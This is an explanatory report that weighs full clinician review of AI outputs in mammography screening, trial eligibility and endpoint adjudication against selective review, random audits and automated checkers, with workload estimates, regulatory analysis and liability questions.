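# Human and automated review of AI-generated clinical decisions in trials and screening

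## Why the number of outputs outgrows the number of reviewers

Hospitals, screening programmes and drug companies use artificial intelligence (AI) to make judgments about individual patients that clinicians used to make alone. Software scores mammograms for signs of cancer, compares medical records with the entry criteria of clinical trials, and classifies what happened to trial participants during a hospital stay. Each of these results is an output. Some outputs are wrong, and people disagree about who or what should catch the errors. Some think a clinician must check every output, others think clinicians should check only a chosen or sampled part, and others think different software should do much of the checking. The dispute arises because software produces outputs faster than clinicians can read them.

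An output becomes a clinical decision when it changes a patient's care or a trial's data. For example, *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on a German system that gives each breast screening examination a score between 0 and 1 and tags the least suspicious ones as "normal" in the radiologist's worklist. Radiologists in that study could still read the tagged images. If a programme relied on the tag alone, a woman would get a negative result without any doctor having seen her mammogram.

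Suppose a participant in a trial of a heart drug spends three nights in hospital with chest pain. A language model processes the discharge letter and blood results and classifies the stay as a heart attack. That classification adds one event to one arm of the trial, and the difference in events between the arms determines whether the drug appears to work.

### Review before AI

Both fields had elaborate human review long before AI. Most organised European screening programmes use double reading, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* (Hovda, Holen and Hofvind, 2026) describes the Norwegian version. The two radiologists work independently and score each breast from 1 (negative) to 5 (high suspicion of cancer). If either gives a score of 2 or more, radiologists discuss the case at a consensus meeting and decide whether to call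 the woman back for further tests. In 2024 they discussed 7.2% of examinations, recalled 3.2% of the women and found cancer in 0.63%.

Large trials have a similar arrangement for their endpoints, the events (deaths, strokes, heart attacks) by which they measure a treatment. A clinical events committee of specialist physicians adjudicates each reported event, meaning it decides whether the event meets the trial's definition. *When do we need clinical endpoint adjudication in clinical trials?* (Held, 2018) describes the usual steps. An endpoint office collects hospital notes, heart tracings, laboratory reports and scans, checks that the file is complete, and sends it to two physicians, who review it independently without knowing which treatment the patient received. The event is closed if they agree on every point. Otherwise, they settle the disagreement between themselves or pass it to a meeting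 of senior specialists. The process is costly, and Held reports a long-running argument about whether it changes trial results enough to justify the money.

The Duke Clinical Research Institute (DCRI), a trials organisation at Duke University in North Carolina, has run such committees since 1998. Its fact sheet *Clinical Events Classification* (2026) lists more than 550,000 completed adjudications. It also lists 78,000 events that went to committee and took 17,500 hours of reviewers' time, or about 13.5 minutes each.

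The review workload for a single trial is manageable. *Characterization of cardiovascular clinical events and impact of event adjudication* (2018) describes STABILITY, a trial in 15,828 patients with stable coronary heart disease, in which two reviewers looked at each reported event. The committee reviewed 7,096 events, which would take about 1,600 hours at the pace of Duke's committee, or one person's working year.

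### The Duke meeting

DCRI's *AI in Clinical Development* states that human oversight remains necessary, but that "reviewing every AI output is not feasible at scale". The brief comes from a meeting DCRI held on 21 and 22 January 2026, where researchers, regulators, funders, drug companies, technology developers and patient organisations discussed AI in late-stage trials and in studies of treatments already on the market.

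The participants sorted uses of AI into three levels of risk, which determine how thoroughly a sponsor should validate a tool:

- Low-risk tools draft documents, summarise them or route work, and need only light checks.
- Intermediate-risk tools inform how a trial runs or how analysts treat its data, and need focused validation of the elements most critical to quality.
- High-risk tools directly affect endpoints, conclusions about cause and effect, or decisions that reach patients. They need rigorous analytic and clinical validation.

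In the participants' view, treating all three alike was a main reason for excessive validation and for pilot projects that drag on.

The brief names three alternatives to having humans review every output. Risk-tiered escalation sends an output to a human when the stakes are high enough. Uncertainty-based triage sends a human the outputs with the highest model uncertainty. Supervisory agents are programs that run beside the main model, assess the quality of its outputs, monitor for drift (a change in performance as patients or data change) and alert a human when a measure crosses a preset limit. DCRI warns that these agents may make the whole system more complex and fragile, and says they need research of their own.

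The brief gives no figures for "not feasible". Whether the phrase is right depends on the task, and rough arithmetic separates the cases.

### Counting the hours

The reviewers' workload is the number of outputs multiplied by the time each review takes. Dividing that total by the hours one person works in a year gives the number of full-time posts needed. The table uses illustrative assumptions of a 1,600-hour working year, a million mammograms, a hospital of 100,000 patients and ten seconds per eligibility judgment.

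| Task | Reviews | Time per review | Hours | Full-time posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million mammograms, two readings each, at the pace of a reading test | 2 million | 149 s | 83,000 | 52 |
| The same, at a Norwegian planning figure | 2 million | 60 s | 33,000 | 21 |
| The same, at the measured Norwegian mean | 2 million | 41 s | 23,000 | 14 |
| 100,000 patients against 30 trials with 20 criteria each | 60 million | 10 s | 167,000 | 104 |
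| 100,000 patients against 4 trials with 13 criteria each | 5.2 million | 10 s | 14,000 | 9 |

The 149 seconds come from an experiment that Schiaffino, Bernardi and colleagues (2025) cite in their recommendations on AI in breast imaging in *ESR Essentials*. Radiologists took an average of 146 seconds per test case without AI and 149 with it. Routine screening goes much faster, since nearly all the images are normal. Hovda and colleagues found a mean of 41 seconds and a median of 25 across about 438,000 routine readings. That total excludes readings longer than ten minutes, which they assumed had been interrupted. In the German programme, Eisemann and colleagues measured means of 39 seconds for examinations that the software had tagged as normal and 67 seconds for the others. So 52 posts is too high for routine screening, and 14 to 21 is a better estimate.

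In Norway's breast screening programme, reading the images is a small part of radiologists' work. The programme's 16 centres screened about 247,000 women in 2024. Even allowing a full minute per reading and a conservative working year of 1,260 hours, Hovda and colleagues estimated that the reading took only 6.5 person-years, or 9% of the radiologists' total work. Replacing one of the two readers with AI would save 3.3 person-years.

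Following up suspicious findings takes more time. Consensus meetings took another 2.9 person-years, and assessing recalled women took 6.2. If AI raised the recall rate from 3.2% to 5.5%, the extra assessments would take 4.6 person-years, more than removing one reader would save. Counting only outputs and the seconds spent on each therefore leaves out the work that extra false alarms create, and overstates the time a programme saves by dropping a reading.

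### A shortage of readers

Radiologists in screening programmes already read every exam, and in most European programmes each exam is read twice. Calling human review of every exam "infeasible" in screening can therefore only mean that there are too few radiologists or that their time costs too much.

In the United Kingdom, the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which had returns from every department, reports a shortfall of 32% of the consultant radiologists needed, or 2,313 full-time posts, up from 29% a year earlier. The College forecasts a 40% shortfall by 2030 if nothing changes. Over the past five years, the number of complex scans has grown by 5.9% a year and the consultant workforce by 3.9%. The College expects 22% of breast radiologists and 21% of all consultants to retire within five years.

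These figures need careful reading because the College campaigns for more posts, the shortfall is based on its own estimate of need, and that shortfall covers all of radiology, where a CT scan can take far longer to report than a mammogram. The census does show that time spent reading normal mammograms is urgently needed for other work, though not that British screening is about to run out of readers. Demand within screening will probably grow too, because recent guidelines, as Eisemann and colleagues note, extend the invitation to women in their forties and early seventies.

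AI has not relieved the pressure so far. Three-quarters of British radiology departments use it in some form and over half use it to help interpret images, but nearly three-quarters of those using it for interpretation told the Royal College of Radiologists that it had made no difference to their workload. This is unsurprising if a radiologist still reads every image after the software has processed it. Departments save time only when someone reads fewer images, which is the change the screening trials address.

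### Outputs that nobody produced before

Matching patients to trials is different, because no hospital ever had staff compare every patient with every open trial. Research nurses looked for candidates for one study at a time, usually among patients in the relevant clinic. *The potential of artificial intelligence in clinical trials* (Aggarwal and Bhatt, 2026) describes a language-model system that checked heart-failure patients against 13 criteria for about $0.11 per patient, compared with an estimated $34.75 for conventional screening in a late-stage trial. At that price a hospital can afford to screen every patient, and the number of outputs then depends on the number of patients times the number of trials times the number of criteria.

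That multiplication produces the 60 million judgments in the table, or 600 per patient, which would take 100 minutes to check at ten seconds each. This total is a worst case. A reviewer doesn't need to check a man with a broken hip against all 20 criteria of a breast cancer trial, because his diagnosis already rules him out. In *AI-Driven Patient Screening for Clinical Trials in Pancreatic Cancer*, a pilot study with 85 patients, the median number of candidate trials per patient was four, and there were 341 patient-trial pairs in total. With four trials per patient and 13 criteria per trial, the hypothetical hospital would need nine reviewers instead of 104.

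A large hospital could hire nine reviewers, but that number depends heavily on how the hospital filters patients before the model runs, and just as heavily on the ten-second review time. Ten seconds is enough to compare a judgment with a quoted sentence from the record but too short to find a sentence that the model missed. Reading the record itself takes much longer. In *Development and Validation of a Large Language Model Case Identification Strategy*, a search for patients with eosinophilic esophagitis, an inflammation of the gullet, took the model 10 to 12 seconds per record and a trained clinician 15 to 20 minutes. At those speeds, a clinician who rereads the whole record can check one output in the time the model produces about a hundred.

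The tasks with the most outputs are not always the riskiest. DCRI counts tools that screen records for possible participants as low-risk, though their outputs run into the millions. It puts endpoint determination at the high-risk end, but even a large trial has only some thousands of events, and a committee already reviews them all. Volume alone is therefore no reason to drop full review of endpoints. The low rating for eligibility screening is also open to question, because a missed error may expose a patient to a drug that the protocol forbids for people with their condition.

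Wearable devices are the clearest example of a source that produces more data than people can review. Aggarwal and Bhatt mention home blood pressure monitors, digital scales and continuous glucose sensors, all of which record between visits, when a conventional trial would collect no data. If 1,000 participants wore sensors that measured glucose every five minutes for a year, the sensors would produce 105 million readings, and a clinician who spent one second on each would need 18 working years. Software can condense the readings into one chart per participant per day, which would take about two working years to review at 30 seconds a chart. But the clinician would then be reviewing a summary, and nobody would have checked what the software left out. DCRI describes a first pass by AI over such data as practical and low-risk, and expects the volume of data to outgrow human review in any case.

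When software talks to patients, the timing of review matters more than the hours it takes. A clinician can read a transcript the next morning, but by then the patient has already received the advice. Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues (2026) observe in *Generating Real-World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* that reviewing every reply before delivery may be impossible, because no member of the clinical team is present in each conversation. Because these replies reach patients directly, they can also fall into DCRI's highest risk level.

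### Forms of oversight

Poursoltan and colleagues classify oversight by when a human reviews the output. In silent deployment, or silent running, the software processes current patients' records but sends its outputs only to a log. Staff compare the logged outputs with what later happened to the patients. This shows them how well a sepsis warning, for example, works in their own hospital before it can affect anyone's care.

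With a human in the loop, a clinician reviews each output and decides whether to use it before it takes effect, as when a doctor edits a drafted reply to a patient. With a human on the loop, the system acts first, and staff check selected actions and escalations while it runs or shortly afterwards. Escalations are cases the system passes to a human because they crossed a preset limit. Poursoltan and colleagues add a fully automated arrangement, in which the software completes routine work and people handle escalated cases and monitor safety. They do not regard automation as the natural goal, and expect many uses to keep a human in the loop permanently.

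A human in the loop reviews every output for as long as the system runs, whereas the workload of a human on the loop depends on how many cases the system escalates and how many others staff choose to inspect.

A separate choice is how many outputs a human sees. In full review, a clinician checks every output before it takes effect. In selective review, clinicians check only the outputs that a risk or uncertainty score flags. The drug company Bristol Myers Squibb provides an example from cancer research, where analysts must decide at each change of drugs whether a patient has started a new line of treatment. In *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) use a language model to make these decisions and pick out the doubtful cases for clinicians. They use the clinicians' answers to estimate the residual error rate, the share of all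 outputs that are still wrong after review.

In a random audit, clinicians check a random sample of outputs, mainly to estimate how often the system errs. An automated checker is software that examines another system's outputs and passes them, blocks them or escalates them to a human. The supervisory agents in the Duke brief are automated checkers that run continuously and also monitor for drift.

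## The case for a clinician reviewing every output

Having a clinician review every output is closest to how medicine worked before AI, and many clinicians, lawyers and patients want to keep it that way. They argue that a clinician knows things about a patient that the record omits, can recognise kinds of error that nobody planned for, and can answer for the decision. The law supports them only in part, because most rules on clinical AI require effective oversight of the system and few require a person to check each result.

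### What a clinician adds

*Human-in-the-Loop Artificial Intelligence*, a systematic review, describes a model that helps diagnose prostate cancer from MRI scans. The software proposes an assessment, and a radiologist confirms, changes or rejects it, partly using information about the patient that the algorithm does not have. Similarly, a model screening patients for a trial with weekly infusions may find a man eligible because his record meets every criterion. The nurse who sees him each month knows two facts missing from his record, that he has stopped taking his tablets and that he cannot leave his wife alone for a day.

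This argument is stronger when the reviewer has met the patient. Radiologists in a screening programme and physicians on a clinical events committee usually have not. They see much the same material as the software, so full review in these settings needs a different justification.

One possible reason for a clinician to review every output is that they may catch errors nobody foresaw. A risk score can send clinicians only the kinds of case that its designers thought of. Suppose a hospital laboratory changes the unit in which it reports troponin, a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle, from micrograms to nanograms per litre. A result of 0.01 becomes 10. A model that expects the old unit would classify ordinary chest pain as a massive heart attack. If it did so with high confidence, an uncertainty score would not flag the output. A cardiologist reading the same file would see an absurd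 blood result alongside mild symptoms and a normal heart tracing.

Bignami, Russo and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Innovation and Control*, recommend human review of diagnosis, triage and treatment decisions partly as a safeguard against unexpected behaviour by the model. They also call it a safeguard against automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite other evidence against it. This is odd, because automation bias is a failing of the human reviewer. Review protects against unexpected errors only if reviewers stay alert enough to notice them.

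One argument for clinician review is that someone should be responsible for each decision, whether or not the reviewer catches more errors. *Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization*, an article on the legitimacy of clinical AI, argues that patients should be able to find out who is answerable for a consequential decision, ask for a human to reconsider it, learn the reasons, and obtain a remedy if it caused avoidable harm. A named physician can meet the family, explain what she saw and lose her licence if she was careless. UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which its member states adopted in 2021, also reserves final decisions on diagnosis and treatment for humans.

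### Who asks for full review

Few defenders of human review ask for it on literally every output. Most mean every output that decides something important about a patient.

Radiologists' organisations have come close to the strict view. In a joint letter of June 2020, which predates the large screening trials, the American College of Radiology and the Radiological Society of North America told the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the agency was unlikely to be able to assure the safety of autonomous AI in radiology without much more rigorous testing and surveillance.

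Health Action International's *Medical AI at Risk* (2026), a brief by three legal scholars, reports a warning from the Standing Committee of European Doctors that health professionals would lack the support they need to use AI systems safely if the EU removed hospitals' obligations and the requirement to train staff in AI. The scholars add that clinicians need clear guidance on when to rely on AI and when to question it. Neither demand would require a clinician to check every output.

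Ece Kalvaci, a software engineer at the trial company Lindus Health, writes in pharmaphorum's *Agentic AI and the human element* that humans must have final sign-off "at all times". Her article then describes a looser arrangement, in which software of the kind she builds asks for human validation "at critical decision points".

Members of the public also have mixed views. One participant in *Cautious optimism*, a study of public attitudes to medical AI, said that in health care "a human should always be in the loop to ensure accountability and contextual understanding", but was willing to let software run alone in lower-stakes uses. Another worried about a system deciding without a human, but added, "that is the point of having the system, not so?" These are two people's opinions and don't show how common each view is.

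BMJ Future Health (2026) lists the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization as recommending that clinicians review and approve outputs before use, though the binding texts are less strict.

### The European rules

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, which include many AI medical devices. Article 14 governs how companies design these systems. The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people be able to oversee the system effectively while it is in use, through measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, remain aware of automation bias, override a result and stop the system.

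Article 14 requires people to confirm every result only when a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data. At least two competent people must separately verify each identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. The drafters could have required a check on each result in medicine too, but they did not.

Article 26 binds the deployer, which in health care is usually the hospital. Paragraph 2, as quoted in the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Paragraph 3 leaves the hospital free to organise its own staff for this. A hospital could probably satisfy both articles with selective review if the manufacturer's instructions allow it and the arrangement suits the risk.

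These duties do not yet apply. Under the amending regulation, published on EUR-Lex, they start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as triage of emergency patients, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are covered only if their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A private clinic could therefore use an unchanged mammography system for years without the duties applying.

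Hospitals may need the extra time. *The EU AI Act* (Dennstädt, Hastings and colleagues, 2026), a guide for hospitals, cites an EU study in which only 26% of hospital representatives felt ready for the Act. The guide uses the old deadline of August 2026.

The duties may also be reduced before they take effect. By August 2027 the European Commission must specify where equivalent requirements in medical device law can replace them. Health Action International's brief opposed a more drastic change that would have removed medical devices from the core high-risk rules. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, a law firm briefing, reports that the final compromise kept devices under those rules. But Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation*, another law firm briefing, reports that a separate Commission proposal on medical devices would remove them.

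The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, comes closer to requiring a human in each decision. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Ireland's Data Protection Commission, in *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, lists the exceptions as explicit consent, necessity for a contract, and authorisation by law. Even then, the law requires safeguards, which may include a right to human intervention. For decisions that use health data, Article 22 narrows the exceptions to explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

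If a screening programme sent out negative results based only on a software tag, the women could plausibly claim protection under Article 22, since a missed cancer can seriously affect a person's life. The programme would then need their consent or a specific law allowing the practice, and a woman could ask for a human to look at her images. Article 22 would not require a radiologist to read the images of women who had consented and did not ask for this.

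Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to a decision if a human takes part before it is final, as *A health-conformant reading of the GDPR's right* explains. That gives hospitals a reason to add a reviewer in name only, but the EU's Court of Justice has made it harder to avoid Article 22 this way. In December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, it held that a score is itself an automated decision if the lender who receives it "draws strongly" on it. The same reasoning might apply when a doctor approves whatever the software proposes. Britain has replaced Article 22 with provisions under which the test is whether there was "meaningful human involvement", while the original remains in force in the EU, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records.

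### Trial guidelines and American rules

Drug trials follow ICH E6(R3), a guideline that regulators and drug companies finalised through the International Council for Harmonisation in January 2025. The investigator, the doctor who leads the trial at a hospital, may delegate tasks but remains ultimately responsible for them. A qualified physician on the investigator's team is responsible for medical care and decisions within the trial. The sponsor, usually a drug company, remains responsible for work it hands to contractors. It must also validate computer systems in proportion to their importance for patients' safety and the reliability of the results. The guideline does not require a clinician to check each output of such a system.

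Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, point out that a hospital can use a tool to list candidates, summarise patients' records or flag safety signals without the trial's protocol mentioning it. An inspector may later be unable to reconstruct how the tool influenced a decision, but the investigator is still responsible for that decision.

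The FDA does not generally require a clinician to review a medical device's conclusions. In 2018 it authorised IDx-DR, which examines photographs of the retina for diabetic eye disease and gives a result without a clinician's interpretation. American law exempts software that advises clinicians from regulation as a device if, among other conditions, it does not analyse medical images and it lets a health professional independently review the basis for its recommendations. The exemption does not require the professional to carry out that review each time.

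For AI in drug trials, the FDA's January 2025 draft guidance asks sponsors to rate a model by how much its output influences a decision and how serious a wrong decision would be. The evidence the sponsor must supply depends on that rating. When a clinician separately assesses every output, the model has less influence, so the sponsor should need to prove less about it.

Stricter rules exist in some American states and in national screening programmes.

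| Rule | Where it applies | What a human must do |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1120, in force since January 2025 | Health insurers' decisions about whether care is medically necessary | A licensed clinician makes any decision to deny, delay or change care on these grounds |
| Texas SB 1188, in force since September 2025 | Practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or treatment recommendations | The practitioner reviews all records that the AI creates |
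| Illinois HB 1806, in force since August 2025 | Psychotherapy | A licensed professional reviews and approves AI-generated treatment plans |
| US federal mammography standards | Every mammography facility | A qualified physician interprets each examination |
| German breast screening rules | The national programme | Two physicians read each examination independently |
| British breast screening practice | The national programme | Two trained readers, some of them radiographers, read each examination |

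The Texas law comes closest to making full review a general rule, since it covers diagnosis in any specialty. California's law covers insurers and would not apply to a hospital that used software to read scans. The mammography rules are older than today's AI and concern the image, so a physician who reads the image and ignores the software's score still complies. But they would stop an American clinic from issuing a result based only on the software's output.

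### Who is liable

When a clinician has approved a wrong output, a court in most countries would apply the usual negligence test, which is whether a competent colleague would have accepted it in the same circumstances. The hospital is normally liable for its employees' negligence, and the patient may also be able to sue the manufacturer over a defect. In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards, whose members license American physicians, adopted a policy that makes physicians who use AI responsible for responding appropriately to its recommendations. Under the policy, they should also be ready to give reasons for following or departing from those recommendations.

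If no clinician has reviewed the output, a court has no clinician's judgment to examine, and the patient would have to sue the hospital, for running the system without review, or the manufacturer. The American Medical Association holds that developers of autonomous systems are best placed to manage liability for the systems' failures and should carry insurance for it. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will help patients who sue manufacturers. It applies to products that come onto the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. The injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. Courts have decided few cases about clinical AI, so lawyers still reason largely from older cases about devices and missed diagnoses.

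In a trial, unlike in screening, a misclassified endpoint usually harms the trial's result rather than a patient who could sue. If a regulator refuses to rely on the data, the sponsor bears the loss.

Full review thus tends to move liability towards clinicians, and critics object that it may do so without making patients safer. W. Nicholson Price II, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues that current oversight relies too heavily on individual clinicians to review each recommendation and use it safely, as The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026) reports. *Beyond Automation*, an article on medical responsibility, warns against assigning responsibility by "placing a human signature at the end of an algorithmic pathway". Abulibdeh (2026), in *Who's really in the loop?*, calls the practice symbolic reassurance. A manufacturer that instructs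 clinicians to confirm every result can also cite that instruction in its defence when a result is wrong, which gives it less reason to reduce errors.

Many clinicians still seem to want more oversight. The Regulatory Review cites an American Medical Association study in which two-thirds of health professionals reported using AI at work and many saw a need for "increased oversight" of it. That is compatible with Price's view, because a regulator or a hospital committee can provide oversight as well as a clinician. A defender of full review can also accept much of the criticism and reply that hospitals must give reviewers what they need to do the job well.

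### Four conditions for meaningful oversight

What reviewers need is the subject of a commentary by Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen, the product of a collaboration between Duke Health and the Dutch hospital Erasmus MC. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises it. A clinician's involvement does not count as meaningful oversight on its own, the three argue, and human judgment protects patients only under four conditions:

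- Knowledge of the system. A reviewer should know, for example, which groups of patients the software has performed badly on.
- Time to assess its outputs.
- Authority to challenge its recommendations. A junior doctor who has to justify every disagreement to a superior has little of it.
- Practical ability to intervene. Permission to overrule the software is worth nothing if it has already sent the patient her result.

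The Duke and Erasmus authors want hospitals to build in these conditions from a system's purchase until its retirement, rather than rely on individual vigilance for safety. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* gives a similar list in more abstract terms, such as "cognitive space" instead of time.

The AI Act covers most of this. Article 14 deals with knowledge of the system and the ability to override or stop it, and Article 26 adds training and authority, but neither mentions time. A hospital's duty to give its overseers "the necessary support" could include enough time for each case, but the text sets no minimum, and a hospital under pressure is unlikely to infer one.

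Full review also depends on clinicians having enough time for each output. If the number of outputs doubles and the staff does not grow, each output gets half the attention. Clinicians would still approve every output, so an auditor who counts approvals would see no change.

How badly this affects a task depends on what a proper check involves. Full review of trial endpoints and screening images keeps work at its current pace, but eligibility screening has no established pace. The hypothetical hospital that needed nine reviewers at ten seconds per judgment would need 16 to 21 if a clinician reread each patient's record once, at 15 to 20 minutes per record. It would need them again each time it rescreened its patients.

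### The cost of waiting

The main objection to full review is that patients have to wait for it. Software can score a scan in seconds, but the result has no effect until a radiologist opens the file. Where specialists are scarce, patients may get no screening at all unless outputs can be used without review. IDx-DR addresses this problem by letting primary care offices test people with diabetes who would otherwise need a separate visit to an eye specialist. In trial recruitment, a patient with a fast-moving cancer may become too ill to join while she waits for review. Bignami and colleagues, who favour human review for high-stakes decisions, accept that it is "not always practical or necessary" for every output and propose matching oversight to the harm an error could do.

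Software can shorten the wait for urgent cases by putting the most suspicious scans at the top of the worklist, while a radiologist still reads every scan. The total work stays the same, so this does not help a programme that cannot read all its images.

Defenders of full review can also reply that health services could train more reviewers. Training radiologists is slow, because a British doctor spends five years in specialty training after medical school and two foundation years. A doctor who began specialty training this autumn would become a consultant in 2031, too late for the shortage that the Royal College of Radiologists forecasts for 2030. Other staff can learn narrower tasks sooner. Radiographers already read screening mammograms in Britain, and research nurses could check most eligibility judgments, with a physician on the investigator's team confirming the patients who enter a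 trial.

The reply is most convincing for mammography and endpoint adjudication, where the number of cases depends on how many women a programme invites or how many events a trial records. Planners can forecast both and hire accordingly. It is weakest for eligibility screening, because a hospital can double its outputs in a day by adding trials to the model's list, but training another reviewer takes months at best.

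## The case for reviewing only some outputs

When clinicians review every output, they give obvious results as much attention as doubtful ones. Supporters of selective review would have them concentrate on the outputs most likely to be wrong and audit a random sample of the rest, in case the software is less reliable than it seemed.

### Price's proposal

Nicholson Price, a Michigan law professor, objects to making individual clinicians the last check on AI and has proposed an alternative. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI* (Price, 2025), he argues that physicians are poorly prepared for the task and that giving them final responsibility does not fit how hospitals now work. Michigan Law's introduction to an interview with him describes physicians as often unavailable as overseers, ineffective, or both. For example, a rural clinic may have nobody qualified to question a brain scan result,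 while a specialist at a city hospital may not have time.

Price gives the example of an algorithm that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays. It worked well at the hospital that developed it but failed at others, because it had learned features of that hospital's surroundings instead of signs of disease. A radiologist reading one image at a time would have struggled to discover this, since most of the answers at the first hospital were right. The fault became clear only when someone compared results across hospitals.

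Price therefore wants most scrutiny to happen before a product reaches patients. According to The Regulatory Review's summary of the proposal, the FDA and bodies such as the Coalition for Health AI, an American medical organisation, should test how well a system performs with minimal clinician oversight. Once it is in use, experts would spot-check random samples of its outputs. Where clinicians stay involved, regulators and hospitals should give them a limited, clearly defined job and train them for it.

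When specialists correct the software during a trial, the results depend partly on their corrections. A clinic without specialists would get worse results from the same product. If developers had to show that their systems were safe with little supervision, such a clinic would know whether a product was safe for it to use.

Hardian Health's *Clinician in the AI Loop* applies similar reasoning to chest X-rays, proposing that a human regularly audit a sample of outputs instead of reading every image. It also urges manufacturers to claim, when they have enough evidence, that clinicians can "rely" on their products, which goes further than the usual instruction to "review" the outputs. Hardian Health is a consultancy that advises makers of medical AI, so it has a commercial interest in the question.

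But spot-checks also need experts. Price acknowledges that smaller and poorer hospitals lack the staff to test AI locally, and the same hospitals would struggle to run spot-checks. A regulator, the manufacturer or a group of hospitals would have to run them instead. Random checks also catch few of the individual errors, so others want clinicians to focus on the outputs most likely to be wrong.

### How selective review works

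Selective review has four steps:

1. The model, or a second program, gives each output a score for how likely it is to be wrong.
2. Staff set a threshold on past cases for which clinicians have already established the right answer. They sort these by score and count the errors on each side of every possible cut-off.
3. New outputs with scores beyond the threshold go to a clinician, who confirms or corrects them.
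4. The rest take effect without review, apart from any that a random audit picks out.

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 past outputs, 50 of them wrong. Sending the 400 most doubtful to clinicians might include 40 of the errors and leave 10 unreviewed. Sending the 600 most doubtful might include 46 and leave 4. The choice between these cut-offs depends on how much staff time the hospital has and how much harm an unreviewed error could do.

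The simplest source for the score is the model's stated confidence. Another is whether the model answers "unknown" when allowed to. *Rethinking LLM Verification* (2026) tested this on medical questions and found that "unknown" answers from GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-R1 were associated with lower confidence, so they give some indication of where a model is likely to fail. The paper's method then looks up those cases in SNOMED CT, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms, to try to resolve them.

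A system can also check an answer against the patient's record. *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026) describes a program that proposes diagnoses from clinical notes in several languages. The program accepts a diagnosis only if the model's confidence reaches a threshold, the symptoms in the note support the diagnosis, and the language of the note poses a low risk of error. Otherwise the case goes to review, so even a diagnosis with 99% confidence is reviewed if the note contradicts it.

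The harm an error could do matters as well as its probability. Ballerini (2026), in *Human-In-The-Loop In AI Validation And Control*, recommends that trial sponsors weigh the impact of a wrong output, the system's uncertainty and how easily a reviewer can understand the result. Her hypothetical example is software that sorts reports of side effects during a trial. It processes clearly minor events with little oversight, but immediately sends a medical expert any vaguely worded report that might describe a serious reaction.

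Selective review does not always save much work. An early system in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* diagnosed heart attacks from hospital discharge summaries. Its F1 score, which combines the share of heart attacks found with the share of heart attack diagnoses that were right, was 0.74 when it handled every patient. Reaching 0.90 meant deferring 49% of patients to experts. The experts' workload also depended heavily on how the system chose which patients to defer. With a target of 0.88, the method deferred 38% of patients, while an older method that ignored uncertainty deferred 55%.

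### What a confidence score has to get right

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the model is right, so about 90% of the outputs given 90% confidence should be correct. When language models state their own confidence, it is often poorly calibrated. They produce the number as they produce the rest of the answer, by predicting likely text, and may have no record of how often they were right in similar cases.

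A confidence score is useful for choosing what to review if it tends to be lower for wrong outputs than for correct ones, which good calibration alone does not guarantee. A model that is right 95% of the time and gives every output a confidence of 95% is perfectly calibrated, but a clinician cannot use its scores to choose which outputs to review. A model that gave 99% to all its correct answers and 97% to all its wrong ones would be far too confident in the wrong ones, but a threshold of 98% would separate the two groups perfectly.

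Selective review needs a score that ranks doubtful outputs above safe ones, so that clinicians read the right cases. The score must also be calibrated to estimate how many errors remain in the cases they do not read. If calibration is poor, staff can instead set a threshold using past cases and count the actual errors on each side of it. That count is a reliable guide only while new cases resemble the old ones, an assumption that can fail badly at another hospital, as Price's pneumonia algorithm shows.

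The Bristol Myers Squibb study of cancer treatment histories had both problems. Oni and colleagues had GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, decide whether a new line of treatment had begun and rate its confidence in each decision from 0 to 10. The model disagreed with clinicians on 56 of 780 decisions, or 7%. It gave 96% of its decisions a confidence of 8 or more. These scores were reasonable on average but were little help in identifying which decisions were wrong.

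The problem got worse when the researchers combined decisions into a score for each patient. They counted a patient as correct only if every decision was right, so they multiplied the confidences. A patient with six decisions at 90% each gets a score of 53%, even if the case is routine. The score therefore mostly reflected the length of a patient's history. It was also too low, and differed from the model's actual accuracy by an average of 28 percentage points.

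### Ten thousand outputs

Suppose a hospital's software produces 10,000 outputs and 500 are wrong. Selective review sends clinicians 4,000 outputs, including 400 of the wrong ones. The clinicians catch 75% of the errors they see, or 300. They miss 100, and another 100 take effect without review, so 200 errors remain.

Under full review, clinicians who also caught 75% of errors would correct 375 and leave 125. But they would have two and a half times as many outputs to read. If the extra load lowered their catch rate to 60%, full review would also leave 200 errors.

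| Arrangement | Outputs read | Errors among them | Catch rate | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective review | 4,000 | 400 | 75% | 200 |
| Selective review with a better scorer | 4,000 | 480 | 75% | 140 |
| The same number of outputs, picked at random | 4,000 | 200 | 75% | 350 |
| Full review, no effect of load | 10,000 | 500 | 75% | 125 |
| Full review, tired reviewers | 10,000 | 500 | 60% | 200 |

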